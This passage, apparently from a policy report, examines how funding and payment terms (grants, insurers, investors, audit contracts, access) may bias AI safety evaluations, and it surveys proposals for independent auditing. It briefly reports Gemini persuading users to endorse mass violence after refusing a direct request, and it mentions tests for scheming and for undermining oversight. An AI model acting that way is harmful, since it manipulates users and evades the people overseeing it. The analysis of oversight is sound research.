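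Insurers could fill part of this gap. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe could insist on certain tests or charge careless developers more. But so far, insurers have mainly protected themselves by limiting what they cover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, in October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks because insurers would not offer comprehensive protection. Anthropic was using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's cover.

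Anthropic told investors a year later that the market for AI insurance was still immature, and that the company might not find cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic accident. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company that it would own, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. A developer that insures itself still has reason to avoid accidents it would have to pay for, but no outside insurer checks its tests.

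### Whether investors price the risk

Investors could reward careful testing by paying less for shares in a developer that takes too many risks. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, shortly before the share sale, the investor Brad Gerstner wrote that "the market knows how to price risk". Gerstner's firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, so he had an interest in the sale going ahead. Altman disagreed, saying that worries about safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". He also had an interest, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had already suggested it would probably not be ready to list until the following year.

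Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, after publishing more than 90 pages of risks. We can't tell from the price alone whether investors judged the danger to be small or expected enough profit to make up for it. Their earlier estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again after a general fall in technology shares. Investors seem to have been responding more to financial news than to safety. They also have little reason to allow for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it would happen.

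The share price may even encourage haste if it depends on winning a race that will end soon. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. A company that expects to win or lose everything within a few years is like the developer with the 50% discount rate, because a good reputation will be worth little to it if it loses.

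Hindustan Times, by contrast, argued that a slowdown would barely affect Anthropic's revenue because existing models are more than good enough for most business customers. Both could be right, since Anthropic might keep its present customers through a slowdown and still disappoint shareholders who had invested expecting it to win.

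## Grant programmes and the case that they reward alarming findings

Warnings about an AI model can help to sell it. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software may frighten a regulator, but it is also worth a lot of money to the bank. Anthropic told investors at length how its models might cause a catastrophe, and they still paid more for its shares than the company had aimed for.

Some critics believe that evaluators and safety researchers also benefit when their findings are alarming. Foundations worried about catastrophe give them grants, journalists give them attention and governments give them official work, and all three may be more generous after a frightening result than after a dull one. If so, incentives can bias findings towards danger as well as towards reassurance.

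### Who gains from a frightening result

The policy writer Anton Leicht, who wants evaluations to succeed, makes this argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model. He separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do (its propensities). A new dangerous ability makes a simple headline. A propensity is a rate, and Leicht thinks a 1% rate of misbehaviour makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. Evaluators who work hard to find out which figure is right get little attention for it, so they have a reason to look for another frightening ability instead.

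Developers can benefit from the same results. If an outside evaluator finds that a model can plan and scheme, this supports the developer's claim to be close to human-level AI. Developers also decide which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in a system card. Leicht thinks developers have been skilful at promoting results that are somewhat scary, but not scary enough to stop a release.

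Leicht also worries about the links between evaluators and campaigners. Many prominent evaluators get money from the same sources as policy organisations that want laws to require evaluations, so the policy organisations are in effect arguing for their sister organisations' income. For-profit evaluators can have similar conflicts. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

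David Sacks made a harsher accusation in October 2025, while advising the White House. He said Anthropic was spreading fear to get regulation that suited it and hurt start-ups. Sacks alleged a deliberate strategy, whereas Leicht's argument would hold even if every evaluator and developer were sincere. The accusation also leaves out the risk that a frightened government could stop a developer's sales.

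Leicht argues that if evaluators' results show that current models are seriously dangerous, they should be publicly demanding that developers stop, but he doesn't believe the results show that. If the results only show where the technology is heading, he argues, presenting them dramatically will make people discount later and better-founded warnings. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", so that outsiders can later check who raised false alarms. This check would work best for warnings that developers ignored, because if a developer heeds a warning and no accident follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

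### How accurate reports can give a false picture

Grants could make AI look more dangerous than it is even if every report were correct. Suppose 100 teams each investigate a different possible danger, and ten of the dangers are real. Funders renew the grants of all ten teams that found a danger, but only 30 of the 90 that found none. A quarter of the 40 remaining teams found a danger, compared with a tenth of the original 100. Journalists and officials who consult only the remaining teams will therefore hear of real dangers two and a half times as often as if they had consulted all 100.

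The funders may still have acted sensibly, because a team that has found a real danger has more work to do. The renewals are biased only if a funder with no preference between findings would have renewed more of the other teams' grants. But teams that want another grant may learn from the renewals to study the danger they most expect to confirm, or to check less carefully for software faults when a result is alarming. Their reports would then become less reliable.

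Careless methods could also spread, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation when labs were rewarded for positive results. For a team with a safety grant, a positive result usually means finding a danger, whereas a developer that pays for an evaluation is more likely to welcome a finding that its model is safe. The same process could therefore lead grant-funded teams to overstate danger and developer-funded evaluators to understate it.

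### How scientists adapt to their funders

Researchers have studied the influence of grants in physics and biomedicine for much longer than in AI. For *The art of getting funded* (2006), Laudel interviewed 45 experimental physicists at German universities and 21 at Australian universities, who had become more dependent on outside money as university budgets shrank. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to suit them. Their strategies differed by country, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting the research affected its content, including its quality and how innovative it was.

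Later work suggests that grants usually make research more cautious. Gläser and Laudel's *Governing Science* reviewed studies of how funding changes research and found that scientists moved towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics because they expected reviewers to prefer them. Reviewers also favoured proposals close to an applicant's previous work, so some scientists started new projects by quietly diverting money from existing grants. Most of this evidence comes from what scientists said in interviews, and Gläser and Laudel stress how little anyone knows about how funding affects the content of research.

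They also describe scientists who took a funder's money without following its priorities. When Canada and the Netherlands set up national research programmes in priority areas, Dutch researchers used the money to expand the chosen specialties, while Canadian researchers used it to keep their existing work going. The Dutch had more general funding, so they could afford to add new work. An evaluator short of money might likewise describe its existing work as research on catastrophic risk and change little else.

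Meirmans (2024), in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, set out to test whether competition for grants leads to questionable research practices, such as selective reporting. She brought together 57 researchers in 12 group sessions, half of them in the Netherlands, where 20–30% of grant applications succeed, and half in Switzerland, where 50–60% do. Participants typed their answers anonymously, and of the 317 comments she analysed, 262 were about how funding shapes science, while few were about sloppy or dishonest methods. Participants complained that competition made science predictable, fashionable and short-sighted, and encouraged them to promise too much.

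These complaints fit part of the argument that grants reward alarming findings. When a field's main funders worry about catastrophe, that topic becomes fashionable, and a team may exaggerate how much its test will reveal about it. But the sessions offer little evidence that grants make researchers distort their results, though anonymous comments can't reveal biases that researchers may not notice in themselves.

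Researchers may feel more pressure to adapt their work to funders' interests when a few funders dominate a field. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares biomedical researchers in privately sponsored research centres at one Danish university with those in an ordinary department there. As money became concentrated on the specialties that interested private funders, researchers felt considerable pressure to change what they worked on. AI safety research also depends heavily on a few large funders.

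### What long grants change

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. Capecchi got the grant and spent nearly all his effort on the third project anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for it. He later said that if he had not produced strong data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

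Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this story to introduce their comparison of two ways of funding biologists. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project with defined results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, chooses people instead of projects. It typically supports them for at least two five-year terms and lets them change direction. If it decides to drop a scientist, it keeps funding them for two more years.

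Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still relied on ordinary grants. They excluded scientists without a close enough match in the other group, which left 69 appointees and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes scientists, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

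The Hughes appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% of papers by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The Hughes scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The two groups' output was similar for the first few years and diverged only after four or five, so a study that stopped after three years would have missed the benefit.

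Scientists were not assigned to Hughes funding at random, and the selection panels may have picked people who were about to try something new anyway. The Hughes scientists' extra failures make it harder to argue that the panels simply picked future stars. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues nevertheless think the terms of the funding explain most of the difference.

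If AI evaluators respond in the same way, short grants could encourage alarming findings. A team with six months to produce something will probably choose a test it expects to succeed, and it may count a test as successful only if it finds a danger. A team with five years could risk finding that a feared ability does not exist. However, Azoulay and colleagues measured how novel and influential the papers were, and didn't check whether their conclusions were correct.

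### What it costs to change a topic

A funder can also try to pay scientists to study something new. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much this costs, using NIH competitions for research on narrow topics such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The NIH sets aside about $2–3 million for each competition (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019).

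Myers first compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then looked at which scientists chose to apply. He used software to measure how similar each competition's aims were to a scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Scientists could apply for more money if they were willing to move further from their previous work, so their choices showed roughly how much money would make up for a given change. Myers estimated that it would take about $4 million to get a scientist to accept a 30% change, more than the NIH pays out under any of its common types of grant. A change of one standard deviation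 in similarity mattered as much to scientists as a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the equivalent at an extra $1 million a year.

These changes are small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The average next project, and those one standard deviation either side of it, would all still involve viruses. Examples include a dengue vaccine and a method of tracking genetic changes. Similarity to past work also mattered far more than money when scientists decided whether to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

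These findings suggest that a safety grant of a few hundred thousand dollars is unlikely to turn a sceptic into someone who studies catastrophe. A funder can more easily find people who already believe in the danger and pay them to carry on. As in the example of the 100 teams, where nobody changed their mind, the grant would then do little to change any one person's views but would have a large effect on who can afford to stay in the field.

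Changing topic may be cheaper in AI than in laboratory science. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. An AI evaluator can reuse its computers and much of its software to test for a different danger. Targeted funding can also attract better researchers. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, possibly by enough to make up for the extra cost.

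### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main funders of AI safety research. Its October 2026 grant to Epoch AI alone was nearly three times METR's annual operating budget. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for capability tests, which closed in April 2025, required new tests to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computer systems or undermining human oversight. It also asked for tests that could "rule in" serious risks, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

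A critic could fairly say that this call chose the subject in advance. Anyone who wanted to build a test of something less dramatic, such as whether a model gives good advice about benefits claims, would have needed other funding. The choice also affected governments, because British and American government institutes used tests from an earlier Open Philanthropy programme to examine new models before release.

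But the call also contained safeguards against exaggeration. A low score had to mean that a model would do badly in the real world, and the tasks had to be difficult even for experts. Open Philanthropy pointed out that Cybench, a test it had already funded, did not directly measure the most dangerous hacking skills. A funder that only wanted alarming results would have little reason to ask for harder tests, since models usually fail them at first. The leading models scored under 2%, for example, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, when it first appeared.

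Smaller foundations fund both evaluators and campaigners, as Leicht feared. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth about $1.16 million. Three, worth $763,000, were for evaluation. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000, both for tests of manipulation for the European AI Office, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. Another $301,600 went to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, including the institute that tests models.

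FAR.AI received the grant after finding that Google's Gemini would refuse a direct request for content endorsing mass violence, but would try to persuade users to endorse it. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and reduced how often Gemini complied on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google would have had little reason to do this if the problem weren't real, so the grant seems to have rewarded an accurate warning. To know whether it also reflected a bias towards alarm, one would need to know whether FAR.AI would have received the money if it had found that Gemini refused to persuade users.

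AI companies also fund outside safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with philanthropic partners and more than $10 million. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its partners. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026. These companies may hope for reassuring results, or for solutions to problems they can't solve alone. They may also welcome some alarm, for the reasons Leicht gives. The argument that grants reward alarming findings is therefore easier to apply to a foundation that exists to prevent catastrophe than to a fund with such varied backers.

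### Two results that lowered alarm

In 2025, METR published a reassuring finding, the kind evaluators would have good reason to bury if grants rewarded only frightening ones. METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save them time, and still believed afterwards that it had.

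Many people who worry about AI expect it to speed up its own development. METR's study made that look further off, because it suggested that the AI tools of early 2025 were slowing good programmers down. METR published this result even though it would have disappointed any donors who wanted alarming findings. The study also got a lot of press coverage, which suggests that journalists reward surprise at least as much as fear. METR has since said that newer tools probably do make developers faster.

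A trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Researchers randomly gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet, or the internet alone, for a series of tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

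So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant either. People can therefore cite the four tasks as a reason to worry about biological weapons, or the main measure as a reason not to. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. The researchers published both the reassuring and the worrying figures. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. How far it counts against the argument that grants reward alarming findings depends on who funded it, since developers have more reason than worried donors to welcome a result like this.

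The two studies disprove only the most extreme version of the charge, that safety researchers never publish reassuring results. Both were included because they lowered alarm, so they can't show how often such results are published or how many go unpublished. The laboratory researchers registered what they would measure before they began, so outsiders can check their report against that plan. If every evaluator did this, outsiders could count the tests that never led to a published result and check whether funders renewed the grants of teams that found nothing alarming.

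## The case that the rules of payment matter more than the source of money

Hardly any payer is neutral, so some people think it is a mistake to look for one. They want outside auditors to check AI companies, much as accountants check a company's books, under rules that stop whoever pays from influencing the result. *The Launch of AVERI*, by Brundage, introduced an institute that promotes such audits. Brundage argues that companies shouldn't assess their own safety, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one.

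This school of thought on auditing looks at six terms of an evaluator's work: who pays, who picks the evaluator, what the payment depends on, who sees the findings, who can stop a release, and whether the evaluator can lose access over an unfavorable finding.

### Who pays and who picks the evaluator

Suppose a developer has a borderline model, and five honest evaluators of differing strictness have a 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% chance of failing it. If the developer picks the most lenient, the model has a 20% chance of failing. If a lottery picks, the chance is 50%. The developer pays the same fee in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who picks. A lottery doesn't make the evaluators more accurate, and the strictest may be wrong about the model, but it stops the developer from choosing a lenient one. Researchers have used a lottery to assign pollution auditors in the Indian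 state of Gujarat, so the method is practicable.

The source of money still matters if the payer can stop paying. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. The trust started with $130 million for six years, and it holds the members' contracts instead of Meta. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. This weakens the link between any one company and its evaluator, though a company that dislikes the results could leave a voluntary fund. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require companies to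 pay.

### What the payment depends on

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called on developers to use only evaluators whose pay and other rewards do not depend on their findings. It also ruled out other significant business between a developer and its evaluator. A consultancy that earned $1 million from evaluating a developer and $50 million from other work for it would have a strong reason to keep the developer happy, even if its evaluation fee were fixed.

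Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the faults they find, as US law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. They would forbid extra pay for finding more failures. That rule should appeal to critics who think evaluators profit from alarm, although it would not stop a foundation from favouring teams that report alarming results in its next round of grants.

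### Who sees the findings and who can stop a release

If developers can block reports after reading them, the published reports will look better than the full set. Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews and find serious faults in four, and developers block three of those four. Readers then see seven reports, only one of which describes serious faults.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a clause that would let a developer block publication of a review's findings but not disclosure that the review took place. Readers would at least know that findings had been withheld, but they might also take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices were adequate. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and evaluators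 would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

Even after a full public report, the developer decides whether to release the model unless someone else has the power to intervene. Kalkar and colleagues do not want evaluators to have that power. They treat findings as evidence and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to respond. Charnock and colleagues suggest that serious findings go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

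### When a bad finding can cost an evaluator its access

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be under pressure if it depends on them for access. Suppose donors give a nonprofit $6 million a year because it can examine the leading developers' unreleased models. If one developer shut it out, the donors would cut their grants by $2 million a year for five years. A harsh report that raised the chance of being shut out by 20 percentage points would therefore cost the nonprofit $2 million on average.

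Suppose a second evaluator takes a $500,000 fee from the same developer, but the law guarantees its access and a lottery decides who gets the next contract. A harsh report would not reduce its access or its chance of being hired again. Anyone who looked only at the source of the money would trust the first evaluator more, even though the second has less reason to soften its findings.

A developer can restrict an evaluator's work without shutting the evaluator out completely, by allowing less time, withholding documents or delaying the next review. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators can see and demanded results at very short notice. Charnock and colleagues add that developers who control whether a review happens may be more willing to arrange one when they expect a good result.

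Governments can depend on access too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines a joint test of AI agents in which Kenya took part. Kenya got access through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper proposes giving each participant the model and computing power directly, on written terms that last several years. Participants would still be dependent, but an evaluator with three years of guaranteed access has less reason to fear that its next report will lead to its losing access than one whose access ends next month.

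### Audits at four levels of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits of whole companies as well as their models. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would check a company's safety claims and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, which show how much confidence readers can place in it. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all leading developers. They want the few most advanced developers to reach the second soon, which would require giving auditors more confidential information and a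 view of the whole company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level. Readers who saw a low level would know that a clean report may partly reflect what the auditor could not see. Findings would lapse when their assumptions stopped holding, for example after a major change to the model.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

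Several of the authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became standard. That is a conflict of interest, though people who have done evaluations are also best placed to know which contract terms cause trouble.

### A fund between the payer and the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Licensed outside evaluators, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would do the work. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the companies' fees, assign the evaluations and pay the IVOs.

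Suppose the law requires an evaluation of a new AI tutor for schools. The companies involved have already paid into the fund, in amounts that reflect the size and difficulty of the work. Licensed IVOs with the right expertise send the administrator their plans, which set out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects technically inadequate plans before comparing prices, so the cheapest bid does not win automatically. If several IVOs qualify, the committee can rotate the work among them. A company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot request a different one in the hope of a more favorable report.

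If a company then refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the information is still missing at the end, the IVO can report that it has too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without these rules, a company could pass by hiding information that would have made it fail.

The administrator pays when the IVO finishes collecting data, when it delivers its evidence and when it submits its final assessment. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings, so it has less opportunity to reward the ones it likes. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a shorter statement of the result and its limits. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO can veto.

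Milestone payments have a weakness that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. They reward an IVO for finishing, and it can finish sooner by being careless. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the oversight body to inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones. An IVO that drew unsupported conclusions would have to redo the work at its own expense and might get fewer assignments. Inspections would help only if inspectors could recognise careful work, and the methods for judging it are still immature.

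The proposal also needs institutions that mostly do not exist yet, including the oversight body and the fund administrator. Like *Frontier AI Auditing*, it comes partly from people who work in evaluation and might benefit if companies had to pay for more of it.

### A standard for evaluators, and the problem of shares

The AI Evaluator Forum published a third design, AEF-1, in December 2025. The forum is a network of twelve organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs it. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and comes with a checklist. Evaluators and developers can use it in their contracts without waiting for a new law or institution.

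AEF-1 also addresses the common objection that many people qualified to do outside audits hold shares in AI companies. An evaluator with $2 million of shares in a developer would lose $100,000 if her report lowered the share price by 5%. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 says people must not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its equity. The word "directly" may exclude shares held through an investment fund, but those are usually too small a part of a person's wealth to matter much.

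Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 leaves much larger gaps. He imagines a man, Andy, who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. Andy fears he would lose the job and future evaluations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting, and that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with evaluators' fear of losing access.

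Some of these gaps have known remedies. A waiting period would make the sister's offer worth less, because Andy could not take the job straight away. Donors could disclose their investments. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, former employees can sell theirs before becoming evaluators, once any restrictions on selling expire. Charnock and colleagues favour disclosure and waiting periods, but think it would be impractical to exclude everyone who has had a connection with a leading developer, because few other people have the expertise.

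### What lawmakers have enacted and companies have promised

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access to outside evaluators, who are known as embedded evaluators because they work inside the company. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The table draws on NPR's report and on what Kalkar and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues wrote about the laws and pledges. A dash marks a term for which these sources give no rule.

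| Term | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | Anthropic and OpenAI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Enacted September 2026; IVOs need state designation by 2028 and auditors must register by 2029 | Signed September 2026 | Made September 2026; terms still unsettled in October |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | No | No | No |
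| Who pays? | The developer, which must hire the auditor | — | The developer | The developer, at least for Accenture's work at Anthropic |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer, but the auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" | The state decides who qualifies as an IVO | The developer | The developer |
| What does payment depend on? | — | — | — | — |
| Who sees the findings? | — | — | — | The public, with limited redactions, under Anthropic's proposal |
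| Who can stop a release? | — | — | The developer | The developer |
| Can a bad finding cost access? | Possibly, because the developer hires the auditor | Yes, because no developer has to admit an IVO | Yes | Yes, although Anthropic promised ongoing access |

Illinois is the only one of these that requires developers to undergo an audit. But the developer still hires the auditor, so much depends on what "financially independent" means. The term presumably allows the audit fee itself, since otherwise no auditor paid by a developer could qualify. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework might still pass.

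California has done more to establish who counts as a qualified evaluator, but developers don't have to use the evaluators it approves. Connecticut's pilot programme is also voluntary, but companies verified by an independent verification organisation (IVO) can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. That should persuade more companies to take part, and it also makes a favourable finding more valuable to them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

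The details of the companies' pledges have been harder to settle. Amodei offered evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and said Anthropic would not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build up an evaluation practice. By October, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the industry was arguing over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic was promising only "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves room for disagreement about how much access is enough.

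### Whether the appointing body can stay independent

If companies cannot pick their evaluators, they have more reason to influence the body that picks them. They could lobby for friendly appointments or offer its staff jobs. Kalkar and colleagues propose that separate bodies write the standards, license the IVOs, assign the work and settle disputes, so that a company would have to influence several of them to be sure of a result. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget, and outside accountants would audit it each year.

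Dividing the power helps less if the same small group of people staffs all the bodies. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the AI organisation Guidelight and previously worked both for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Such jobs may simply be where someone learned to evaluate AI. But Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. A lottery doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone in the draw would make. Kalkar and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how to measure ideological conflicts of interest.

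The shortage of qualified people also limits how well a lottery works. If only two organisations can test a model for a particular danger, the developer will have a good idea which one it will get, and strict rules on owning shares or previous jobs may leave only one eligible. Kalkar and colleagues propose training and certifying more evaluators, letting small specialists work together and adding requirements gradually. That will take years. Better payment terms also cannot make up for a lack of reliable tests, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

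Voluntary access is the hardest problem for the auditing school. A developer that dislikes strict terms can refuse to sign them, so evaluators have to choose between weak terms and no access. In their safety frameworks, leading developers still promise outside testing only "as appropriate" or when "available and feasible", as Charnock and colleagues note. The auditing school replies that the law can compel access, as it already does in banking and nuclear power. A draft EU measure would provide for some compulsory access. According to comments by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026), the draft specified that the European Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models cover the models' weights (the numbers that determine how they behave), the systems that run them and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. An evaluator working for the Commission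 would then have a legal right to access, which a developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

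## What drug trials, credit ratings, pollution audits and aircraft certification show

Researchers have little direct evidence on who pays AI evaluators, but they have studied the same problem in other industries for decades. Companies pay for trials of their own drugs, ratings of their own bonds and audits of their own factories. In a few cases the payer changed, or researchers changed it on purpose, which let them compare the results. Drug regulators, space agencies and aircraft makers have also had to finish safety reviews while a deadline or a sales contract gave them reason to hurry.

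### Drug trials

To study sponsorship, medical researchers collect trials of similar drugs, group them by who paid and count how many in each group favour the drug. They can do this because most trial reports name their funders, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.

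Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that its drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions agreed with their results less often, which suggests that some researchers described their findings more favourably than their results justified. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

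Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored drug studies did as well as others at assigning patients to treatments, concealing the assignment in advance and following patients up, and did not report outcomes more selectively. The sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias which standard quality checks cannot explain. One of them, Lisa Bero, complained to Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool for assessing drug studies counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

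A careful trial can still favour its sponsor if the sponsor chooses what to compare the drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials. Most of the industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Suppose a new painkiller helps 50% of patients, the best existing painkiller helps 60% and a placebo helps 30%. A company that tests its painkiller against the placebo will correctly report that it works, but doctors won't learn from the trial that the existing painkiller works better. An AI developer whose safeguards are worse than a rival's could do something similar by comparing its model with one that has no safeguards.

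The comparison has the same weakness as the example of the 100 AI models, because companies may sponsor more trials of products they already have good reason to believe in. The review therefore does not show how much of the difference is a payer effect.

There is some evidence that money influences conclusions more than results. Cochrane also looked at systematic reviews, which summarise other people's trials. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach conclusions favourable to the treatment. Only two studies compared the reviews' results, and they found no evidence of a difference. If the same is true of AI, readers should be warier of a system card's summary than of its numbers.

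### Bond ratings before and after 1974

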